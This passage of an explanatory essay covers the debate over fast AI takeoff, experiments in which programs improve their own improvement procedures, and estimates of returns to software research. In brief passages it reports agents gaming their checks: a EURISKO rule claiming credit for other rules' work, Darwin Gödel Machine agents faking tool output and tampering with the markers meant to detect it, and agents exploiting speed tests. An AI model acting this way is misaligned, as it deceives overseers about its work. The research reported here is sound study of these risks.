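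His middle guess is that starting a runaway process would take much more than an improved optimising compiler and considerably less than many fast copies of John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant mathematician. An AI in that range could improve itself faster than experts could improve it, even if each change looked like the work of a mediocre programmer. He also allows for a less dramatic possibility, that AI contributes very little to its own design until it is about as good as people at computer science.

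### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that ability can leap comes from biology. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and built to a similar plan, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago, yet humans can do vastly more. Perhaps intelligence becomes far more powerful once the last missing part is in place. *Hard Takeoff* calls this only a light suggestion, because a few million years leave room for a long series of changes, each making the next more likely. Yudkowsky is firmer that evolution didn't need ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brain, so he sees no sign that intelligence was getting steeply harder to improve as it approached our level.

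Christiano had replied that developers select for usefulness and evolution did not. When he and Yudkowsky returned to this in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that evolution wasn't trying to make humans good at technology either. Brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of designing nuclear power stations. So at least one modest change to an ape's brain brings ability in thousands of unrelated fields, and AI developers might stumble on its equivalent. Christiano's point weakens the comparison, because it gives a reason why AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly than an ape's, but it doesn't show that no such change remains to be found.

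Language further complicates the comparison with chimpanzees, because much of the gap between us may come from our ability to build on what others have learned, a threshold that a species can cross only once. Yudkowsky takes this seriously but doubts that humans have fully crossed it, since people can't copy a skill directly from one head to another the way programs can copy theirs. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of what language gave our ancestors, and a second leap of the same kind would have to come from something else.

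In 2021 Yudkowsky also asked Christiano to imagine an investor who cared only about fast animals. The investor would have backed cheetahs and ignored humans until humans built cars, by which time it was too late. AI companies might likewise invest in profitable specialised systems and neglect the work that leads to general intelligence. Christiano replied that the relevant task was helping to design better machines, not running, and he expected AI that was merely mediocre at this to be immensely valuable years before any takeoff. Christiano's argument is stronger, because coding agents already do routine work inside AI companies, while cheetahs played no comparable role in the development of cars.

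### Computers waiting for a program

A program might also leap ahead because hardware it could use was already available, which is usually called a hardware overhang. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more, until it has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the fifty years of work would take five. Each later improvement would also apply to far more hardware and so bring a larger gain, which could push *k* above one.

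Yudkowsky saw a subtler overhang in the speed of ordinary processors. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 performed about two billion steps in that time. If someone discovered how to make such machines think well, the machines might think much faster than people from the first day. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff also involves hardware. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he thought a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it.

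*Superintelligence 6* replies that developers have probably used up these overhangs already, and that each gives only one boost anyway. This argument has become more persuasive with time. By 2021 Yudkowsky himself remarked that groups that spent huge sums on computing were producing many of the interesting results, which had been much less true in 2008. A company that already trains its AI on all the hardware it can afford can't suddenly give it 10,000 times more. A better algorithm could still create a smaller overhang. If a new method needed only a tenth of the computation, every data centre that adopted it would in effect have ten times as many chips.

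### One idea, or one narrow skill

Some ideas make a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky gives the example of calculus in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and he expects AI to make a comparable leap when it can do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook as well as its own code. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* concluded that if nothing explosive happens until then, people may have years or decades of warning while AI learns to do lesser things.

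The missing idea might instead come from people. In 2021 Yudkowsky described an AI system that doesn't work at all until somebody tells its makers about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a manageable range. Christiano agreed that this happens constantly to individual projects, but denied that it often happens to the best system in a crowded field, whose makers have already made the easy improvements. In his experience, a fundamentally new method usually starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it after a period of investment that outsiders can see.

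Progress might also be jumpy because designing AI is a narrow job. In Hanson's economy of a hundred sectors, an innovation that doubles one sector's output barely changes the total, and AI research could be that sector. But a researcher has to choose questions, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If AI improves at these skills separately, the jumps will partly average out, unless the skills depend on something in common. Yudkowsky pointed to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, when many abilities seemed to appear at once. Christiano thought that models improved fairly smoothly as they grew, and that a new ability was usually too weak to be much use when first demonstrated.

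### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. A few years earlier, the best programs had needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional. The public saw a machine master the game almost overnight, but specialists recognised most of the methods behind it. Other programs already searched ahead by sampling possible continuations, and researchers had trained neural networks to predict strong players' moves. DeepMind combined the two, added learning from self-play, and used far more hardware than most of its rivals could.

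Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as evidence for a sudden jump, because it broke the trend in playing strength even though little of its technology was new. Christiano attributes the break to more spending. Zen, a leading earlier program, was mostly the work of one programmer, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He estimates that the jump was worth a few years of progress, and guesses that anyone who had plotted playing strength against research spending would have predicted it fairly well, though he says he doesn't know the history in detail.

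If Christiano is right, competition has since made a jump like AlphaGo's unlikely, at least in the approaches that many companies are pursuing. Yudkowsky stressed that inventors often succeed outside the areas where most of the money is spent. The Wright brothers, for example, spent a trivial amount compared with what the world spent on improving travel. Christiano's rule is hard to refute, because one can always explain a jump afterwards by defining the field so narrowly that few people were working in it. He responds by looking at the whole record, in which he thinks such upstarts account for only a small share of progress.

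AlphaGo, like AlphaGo Zero after it, did not change the procedure that improved it, so it is evidence only about how suddenly a strong system can arrive.

### What they were willing to predict

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over EfficientZero, a new program that could learn Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky suggested that it might refute Christiano outright. An outside observer then estimated that the earlier program would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano thought this fourfold gain was unremarkable, since he guessed that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two years before. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and conceded the point, but added that a tenfold gain could have started the kind of takeoff he had in mind.

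Other predictions were harder to get. Christiano expected that when AI's output in a field first matched people's, its impact would take about a year to double again, rather than weeks. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, might start with under $10 million in annual revenue and double each year. AI coding tools have since earned far more than he predicted, although growth can be faster than expected without coming in a jump. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two.

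Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI progress from showing up in economic growth. A vaccine that AI designs in an hour still has to wait for approval, so the economy might grow at its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ended the world. But he accepted that 10 percent world economic growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Christiano complained that a view compatible with almost any run-up shouldn't get credit whenever events surprise people. The complaint is fair, but it affects only how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for past events, not whether a jump is coming.

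Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually gave probabilities for one question, whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts Christiano's probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's above 16 percent. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold medal standard under the human contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had not relied on narrow methods built for the task.

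Taken at face value, Yudkowsky's figure made this outcome twice as likely as Christiano's did. If no AI had succeeded, that would have been much weaker evidence for Christiano, because his figure made failure only about 1.1 times as likely as Yudkowsky's did (92 percent against 84). But the question was how soon AI would reach the standard, and it could have done so through fast, steady progress as well as through a jump. The use of general methods is more relevant to a jump, since it fits the idea that many skills can improve together.

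### What would make each of them right

Whether the jump is sudden depends largely on how long an AI must wait to use its own improvements. If the useful changes are code edits that take effect within hours, the pace could rise abruptly once AI no longer needs people to keep the process going. If each round requires a new training run lasting months, progress will come as a series of separate releases that rivals have time to study, even if *k* is well above one.

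Christiano's picture also depends on the size of individual discoveries. He allows for single ideas that cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, as long as several companies find something similar. His picture fails if only one group has an idea that cuts it by a factor of a hundred, or that makes possible something no amount of computation could do before.

Yudkowsky's view holds only if an AI that can almost do AI research on its own is nearly worthless for it, as most of an aeroplane is worthless if it can't leave the ground. Christiano's holds only if that AI is nearly as useful as one that can. Developers can check this by giving successive models the same research work and recording how much each completes. Small, steady gains over a long series of models would favour Christiano. If several models in a row contributed almost nothing and the next could run the laboratory, Yudkowsky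 would have been right.

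## Have programs already improved their own way of improving?

Programs have been rewriting parts of their own improvement procedure since about 1980. It is harder to tell whether this made them better at further improvement. Most experiments show only that the last version of a program does its tasks better than the first. To show that a program has become better at improving, researchers have to give the old improver and the new one the same starting point and budget, then compare what each produces. Few have done this, and their results are mixed.

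Most of the recent programs consist of a language model and a harness. The model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The harness is ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, stores its notes and selects the next thing to try. A program can rewrite its harness in minutes, and a person can read every changed line, while changing the model usually takes another training run. A better harness can stop an agent from repeating an experiment that failed an hour ago, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge or improve its reasoning. However, the harness often contains the procedure the program uses to improve itself, so a program can change how it improves without changing the model.

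### Rules that rewrote rules

EURISKO could apply its rules of thumb to one another because Lenat had stored them in the same format as the concepts it studied. Each rule had separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how useful it had been. Lenat chose this format after his earlier program AM ran out of interesting discoveries. AM had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of rules, and he thought those rules no longer suited the new concepts it had found.

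The program's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game. In 1981 Lenat entered a tournament in which each player designed a space fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO simulated battles between possible fleets overnight, and in the mornings Lenat threw out bad ideas and encouraged good ones. Their fleet, made up mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships, won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. They then said they would cancel the tournament if Lenat came back. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win and the program 40, and said that neither could have won alone.

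EURISKO was less reliable at writing rules. One new rule got a very high usefulness score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Another was a rule to delete all the rules that the program had written, and it was one of the first deleted. Lenat had to prevent the program from changing some of the code.

Lenat did not measure whether EURISKO found further rules faster with its new rules than it would have with the old ones. He also did not release the program at the time, so other researchers could not separate its contribution from his. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had come to think programs like EURISKO stalled for lack of knowledge.

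The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design in 2003. His Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its code, hardware and goal. It searches for proofs, and rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now would serve the goal better than continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. If the formal description was accurate, the machine would never adopt a rule that merely received credit for other rules' work.

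But such proofs are rarely possible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets a coding agent run tests. The tool seems useful but might confuse an agent built to work differently, and the only way to find out is to try it. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves a practical AI system. Even in theory, the proof guarantees only that a change helps, not how much, so the machine's first improvement might save only a fraction of a second.

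### Testing instead of proof

By 2023 language models could suggest sensible changes to code, and researchers could test the changes instead of proving they would help. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, Eric Zelikman and colleagues began with a short program, the improver. It took another program and a way of scoring it, prompted a language model for several better versions, and returned the highest-scoring one. The improver was a program too, so they ran it on itself, scoring each new improver by how well it improved other programs.

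The improvers got better over several rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The best GPT-4 improver also beat the original on kinds of problems not used to develop it. The successful improvers mostly rediscovered known search methods, such as combining parts of the best solutions so far. The language model stayed the same throughout, which limited how far the process could go.

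The Darwin Gödel Machine extended this approach to a whole coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent studies its test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own harness. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

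After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language models did not change, so the gains came from features such as better editing tools and handling of long texts.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. It did worse than the full system, in which modified agents made the next modifications, so the modified agents seem to have been better at making improvements. A version without the archive also did worse. People had designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not modify either, so part of the gain depended on a procedure that the program could not improve.

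The agents sometimes cheated, too. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field, describes logs in which they faked tool output and tampered with the markers that researchers used to detect the faking. As with EURISKO, people had to keep the final check where the program couldn't change it.

### Faster training from an unchanged improver

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, had a more direct effect on a leading company's AI. In this system, Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one of the routines used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing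 power.

These savings are worth a lot of money, but they did not change how AlphaEvolve searches. They could help it indirectly, because Google could train the next Gemini slightly more cheaply and then use that model in AlphaEvolve. A 1 percent saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that this feedback loop takes months.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a similar process on a much smaller scale. His program, autoresearch, lets a coding agent edit one file, the script that trains a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change only if a fixed measure of the model's accuracy improves. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger model about 11 percent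 faster to train.

That is one success in 35 attempts, and if the 20 changes contributed equally, each gave an improvement of about half a percent. Hanson expects progress to come from many small gains like these, although here a machine found them in two days. The research did not change the agent that did it, and people still chose which code the agent could change and how to score the result. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view that making such choices is one of two abilities that AI still lacks for genuine recursive self-improvement. The other is judging results, without which a self-improving program may stop after the first round.

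### An improver that worked in a new field

The Darwin Gödel Machine could improve its own way of improving because its tasks and its changes to itself both involved programming. An agent that got better at grading essays would not become better at rewriting its own code. The program also relied on instructions from a step that people had written and it could not edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program that could rewrite all of its own code.

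The system ran for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. On new papers, its score rose from zero to 0.71. When the system could not change its improvement procedure, the typical score stayed at zero. The gain is smaller than it looks, because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, not for misjudging the papers.

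The next experiment was an unusually direct test of recursion. The researchers took the improvers that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 attempts to build a program that grades answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They compared these improvers with the original one, and tried transferring only one half of the program at a time.

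| What they carried over from the earlier jobs | Typical gain in grading score after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that does the tasks | 0.10 |
| Only the part that proposes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the improved improver. It had acquired a record of which changes had raised the score and notes on why earlier attempts had failed, both simple tools that any careful researcher keeps. Here too the initial grader scored zero because of its format, so part of the improved improver's advantage was noticing and fixing a simple fault.

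The advantage did not last in a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the improvers could keep changing themselves. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting afresh reached 0.61, a difference small enough to be chance. The original improver had apparently developed much the same methods during the test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that their system improves its ability to improve, but that they haven't shown that it speeds up its own improvement.

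### Eight days and two years

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, comes closer to doing AI development than systems that grade mathematics or review papers. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed amount of money to improve some code, such as a script that trains a model, and sees a score after each attempt. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness and tests the new version on a range of such tasks. It keeps the rewrite only if the results on hidden data beat the best so far. The research agent never sees the hidden results, so it can't aim at them directly, and the fixed budget prevents a new version from winning by spending more.

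The system ran for eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites. It kept seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85, which raised the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over about two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside tests that had not influenced the run. One test was to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the tasks used to select the rewrites. Two more runs of the system produced two and four successful rewrites.

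An experienced engineer would recognise most of the changes. The original agent always built on its best attempt so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The new one divides its efforts among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This cut the typical prompt to between a seventh and a fiftieth of its previous length, which left more money for further attempts. Other changes had no effect, including a new rule for ignoring lucky high scores. When the researchers replayed the rule, they found it had never affected a choice.

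The final agent was also less likely to exploit flaws in a test. The researchers had agents write faster routines for graphics chips, then checked whether the routines were also faster in real training runs. The original agent exploited the speed test in 55 percent of cases, the production agent in 39 percent and the final agent in 32 percent. There were only 38 cases, so the last two figures differ by about three cases.

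Two years is about 90 times as long as eight days, but the human developers deserve part of the credit for the eight-day result. Their production agent did the rewriting, using a more capable language model than the one inside the agents it rewrote. The research agent also started as a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent, which people had designed. The production agent also has to fit into a commercial product, while the run optimised only for the grade. The new agent is complicated, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of its parts produced the gains.

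The main run was also not fully recursive, because the production agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, putting the best research agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the production agent. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the new agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The new agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the production agent took 40. Three runs each were too few to show that this difference was more than luck, and more runs would have cost too much.

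The new agent took over the job without an obvious loss of quality, even though it had begun well behind the production agent. But for the process to accelerate, the new agent would have to do the job better than its predecessor, and the test didn't show that.

### The price of checking

Weco spent far more on testing the rewrites than on thinking of them. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, agents spend on improving themselves. The agents worked through 194 software tasks in sequence with each of two language models. Three of the self-improvement methods searched for better harnesses or reusable skills and tested them on tasks the agent had already done. Testing took 75, 78 and 94 percent of the tokens these methods spent on improvement. All three spent more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves.

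A much simpler method matched or exceeded the accuracy of all three elaborate methods while using about two thirds fewer tokens in total. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its failures and revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens. It then used the revised note without testing it.

Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the result. On one set of 89 tasks, a method called Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens to do the work and 578 million to improve itself. The agent with the note used 214 million for the work and almost none for improvement, and got slightly more tasks right. If Meta-Harness could stop improving itself and keep using 30 million fewer tokens per set than the other agent, it would need about 19 more sets, or 1,700 tasks, to make up for the tokens it used on improvement. Someone with a few dozen tasks would not reach that point,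 but a company whose agents do millions would reach it quickly. The number of tokens needed for testing is therefore a weak reason to think that self-improvement will fail in a large laboratory, though it does limit how many changes a program can try.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to avoid the expense of evaluation. Schmidhuber, who had once required a proof for every change, co-wrote the paper. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes to a coding agent's harness and builds each one separately. The language model then reads the seven versions and combines the ideas that seem compatible into a new agent. ELITE checks that this agent runs, but doesn't test whether it solves problems better.

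ELITE raised its agent's success rate from 60.0 to 85.6 percent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent from the same starting point, but it used those same 60 tasks to choose its changes. It also needed 810 test runs and 43 hours, while ELITE needed no test runs and about five hours. On two other sets of problems, ELITE's agents gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did slightly worse than the one they started from, apparently because choosing changes by their scores on one test had produced agents that were good mainly at that test.

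In one run that Ren and colleagues followed in detail, the first new version that ELITE accepted raised the success rate from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. Four later versions together added only five points, with two setbacks. The later versions may have been no better at improving themselves, or there may have been little left to gain on those 60 tasks. When ELITE started from a different agent with a stronger model, the first accepted version added less than two points, and the sixth brought the total gain to almost twelve. The size of the first step depended heavily on how many obvious faults the starting agent had.

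ELITE still needs some checks on its changes. Without the tests of whether a new agent runs at all, the average success rate ended at 59.4 percent, slightly below where it began. One of the seven trial versions from the first accepted round solved only 3.3 percent of the tasks, so a program that adopted its own changes without testing them could easily ruin its performance.

### Editing the model itself

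None of these programs changed the weights of their language models. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) described a model that edited its own. The researchers gave Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights, its marked answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a limited number of test runs. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to write code that changed the weights directly.

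In one session, the model found that nearly all its finished answers were right, but that most answers hit the length limit before they were complete. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference. Several edits made the results worse, so it discarded them and tried an earlier layer of the network, where a very small change helped.

The best result came from a later session, in which the model raised one setting by the same amount in many of its layers. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points, from about 57 to 64 percent. Fewer answers were cut off at the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. The edit seems to have helped the model finish more answers, which is useful but doesn't mean it learned more mathematics.

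The researchers also damaged a copy of the model so badly that it solved nothing, and told the original model only that some of the copy's numbers were wrong. The original found the damaged part and limited the extreme values there, but it also altered 19 healthy parts. After these changes, the copy scored 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model on the same problems. With only the change to the damaged part, the copy scored 55 percent.

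Smaller models from the same family failed completely. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves, and the 9-billion model submitted its broken version as an improvement. The models differed less in the edits available to them than in how they used evidence. The largest measured first and dropped whatever its tests did not support. Similarly, in the Self-Taught Optimizer, one language model made the improver better and a weaker one made it worse. Models may therefore gain the ability to improve themselves rather suddenly as they grow, although one family of four models is weak evidence for that.

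The experiment was not recursive, because every session began with the original weights and no edited model tried to edit itself again. In the first eight sessions that included an extra check, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times, and each submitted version was more accurate than the one before. That rise could be chance, since three independent attempts of different quality will fall in rising order one time in six. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session.

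### What the first steps have looked like

None of these programs outpaces human experts at improving AI in general. AIDE² comes closest, though only in one narrow job, and it supports the claim that such a program need not be impressive. It beat the grade of Weco's developers by 0.749 to 0.778, with changes they could have made themselves. The improved version of the improver in *Hyperagents* had learned to keep records. EURISKO was far more impressive, beating human players at a game two years in a row, but it led to no lasting self-improvement. In these cases, how impressive a program looked was a poor guide to whether it could go on improving.

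The small gains are weaker evidence about programs that could also improve their model. A frozen model limits what any harness can achieve, so these experiments could hardly have produced an explosion even if one were possible. A program that trained a better model and put it in charge of the next round would not face the same limit. How much it gained would depend on whether further improvements were getting harder to find. The weight-editing experiment does change the model itself, and the ability to do so seems to have appeared abruptly, but the first successful edits still gained only a few points.

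The first such program might also go unnoticed because small improvements are hard to measure. In the ignition test, Weco could not tell after six runs of 50 steps whether its new agent was better at improving agents than the one that had produced it. A 5 percent improvement would probably have been too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. If that is typical, the first AI to improve itself faster than experts could improve it may be at work for some time before even its developers can be sure.

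## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder to find?

Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones usually take more work. But an AI that does its own research becomes a better researcher as it improves. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, provided the amount of work done each month grows faster than the amount each improvement requires. The pace of progress therefore depends on how much harder the improvements get, compared with how much each one adds to the AI's research ability.

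### Twice the software, twice the researchers

Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed set of computers. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work the AI gets from each unit of computation. When it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. If the next doubling requires three times as much work as the last, it will take 50% longer even with the larger workforce, and progress will slow. If it requires only one and a half times as much work, it will take 25% less time, and progress will speed up.

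Returns to research, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, and a workforce twice the size completes it in 0.71 of the time. In general, the growth rate of software efficiency, *S*, is proportional to *S* raised to the power (1 − 1/*r*). This power is positive when *r* is above 1, so growth speeds up as *S* rises, and negative when *r* is below 1, so growth slows down.

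If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's chip example, and without physical limits any number of doublings would fit within about 41 months. When *r* is 0.5, efficiency keeps rising by the same amount every year, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of the laboratory's current efficiency.

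Values of *r* just above and just below 1 are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling takes 11.3 months if *r* is 1.1 and 13 months if it is 0.9. A laboratory would need several doublings and precise measurements to know which value it had, although a thousandfold gain would take under eight years at 1.1 and over fourteen at 0.9. On the day AI first takes over all the research, *r* has no visible effect, because it determines only how each doubling compares with the one before. The pace on that day depends on how much work the AI can do.

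For a while, the starting pace can matter more than *r*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), imagine an AI workforce large enough to complete the first doubling in a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

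### Estimating *r* from human research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software efficiency and human effort have grown. If effort has doubled every year and efficiency has quadrupled every year, *r* is 2.

The best data come from chess. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes how they converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the last, but an *r* of 1, at which doublings would not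 slow down, is only slightly more than one standard error away.

They also estimated *r* for four other kinds of software. The central figures were 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All four are above 1, but the evidence is limited. The researchers had only one average rate of improvement for each field, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. The plausible range for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4. The vision figure also measures how much less computing power training needed, and the reinforcement-learning figure how much less practice a program needed, while the imaginary laboratory depends on how much computing power it needs to run its AI researchers. Epoch AI gives more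 weight to the chess result. Estimates of *r* for the American economy as a whole are around 0.3, so software research does seem unusually rewarding.

Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures upwards. They thought *r* might be up to twice as high because better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training. New abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, might double it again. This gave them a range of roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware and the AI in their scenario would not. These adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range runs from the bottom row of the table above to the top row.

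*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) avoids one weakness of the earlier work by relying mainly on the cost of running models. It estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold, which makes *r* about 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates. The most suitable one, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions from openly available models, would alone put *r* at about 1.4. But the effort figure is based on staff growth at AI companies and leaves out their computers. Ho and Parker Whitfill calculate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that allowing for limited experiment compute cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1.

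### How fast algorithms improve

Much of the uncertainty about *r* comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving. The usual measure is how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models needed about a third as much each year as the year before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) infers a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. That figure includes improvements made after the main training run, but part of the calculation used only two families of models.

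Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for models that had matched earlier ones with less training compute. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they considered this method quite unreliable. In 2026, Ho also estimated a tenfold yearly gain for AI development as a whole.

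*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year. If so, *r* is either close to 1 or about twice that, depending on which of these estimates is used.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Months per doubling | *r* if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 7.6 | 1.0 |
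| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and the lower end would put *r* at about 0.6.

The gains also arrived unevenly, which an average doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that 72 percent of the progress it measured, counted in doublings, came from the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An estimate of *r* that includes the transformer assumes, in effect, that researchers will keep finding ideas of that size at the same rate. The gains also depended on the amount of compute used. At small amounts, a decade of progress may have brought only about a twentyfold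 gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Some better algorithms may therefore be of little use without more hardware.

Even a laboratory with a high *r* would need faster algorithmic progress to compensate if its hardware stopped growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because chips improve 1.5-fold, spending on them rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. If the number and quality of chips were fixed, algorithms would have to improve a little over twice as fast, in doublings per year, to keep effective compute growing at that rate.

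### When AI does only part of the work

The threshold for progress to speed up on its own is *r* = 1 only if doubling software efficiency doubles the whole research effort. A doubling has a smaller effect while people still do much of the work. If a 10 percent rise in efficiency raises research effort by only 5 percent, the threshold is *r* = 2.

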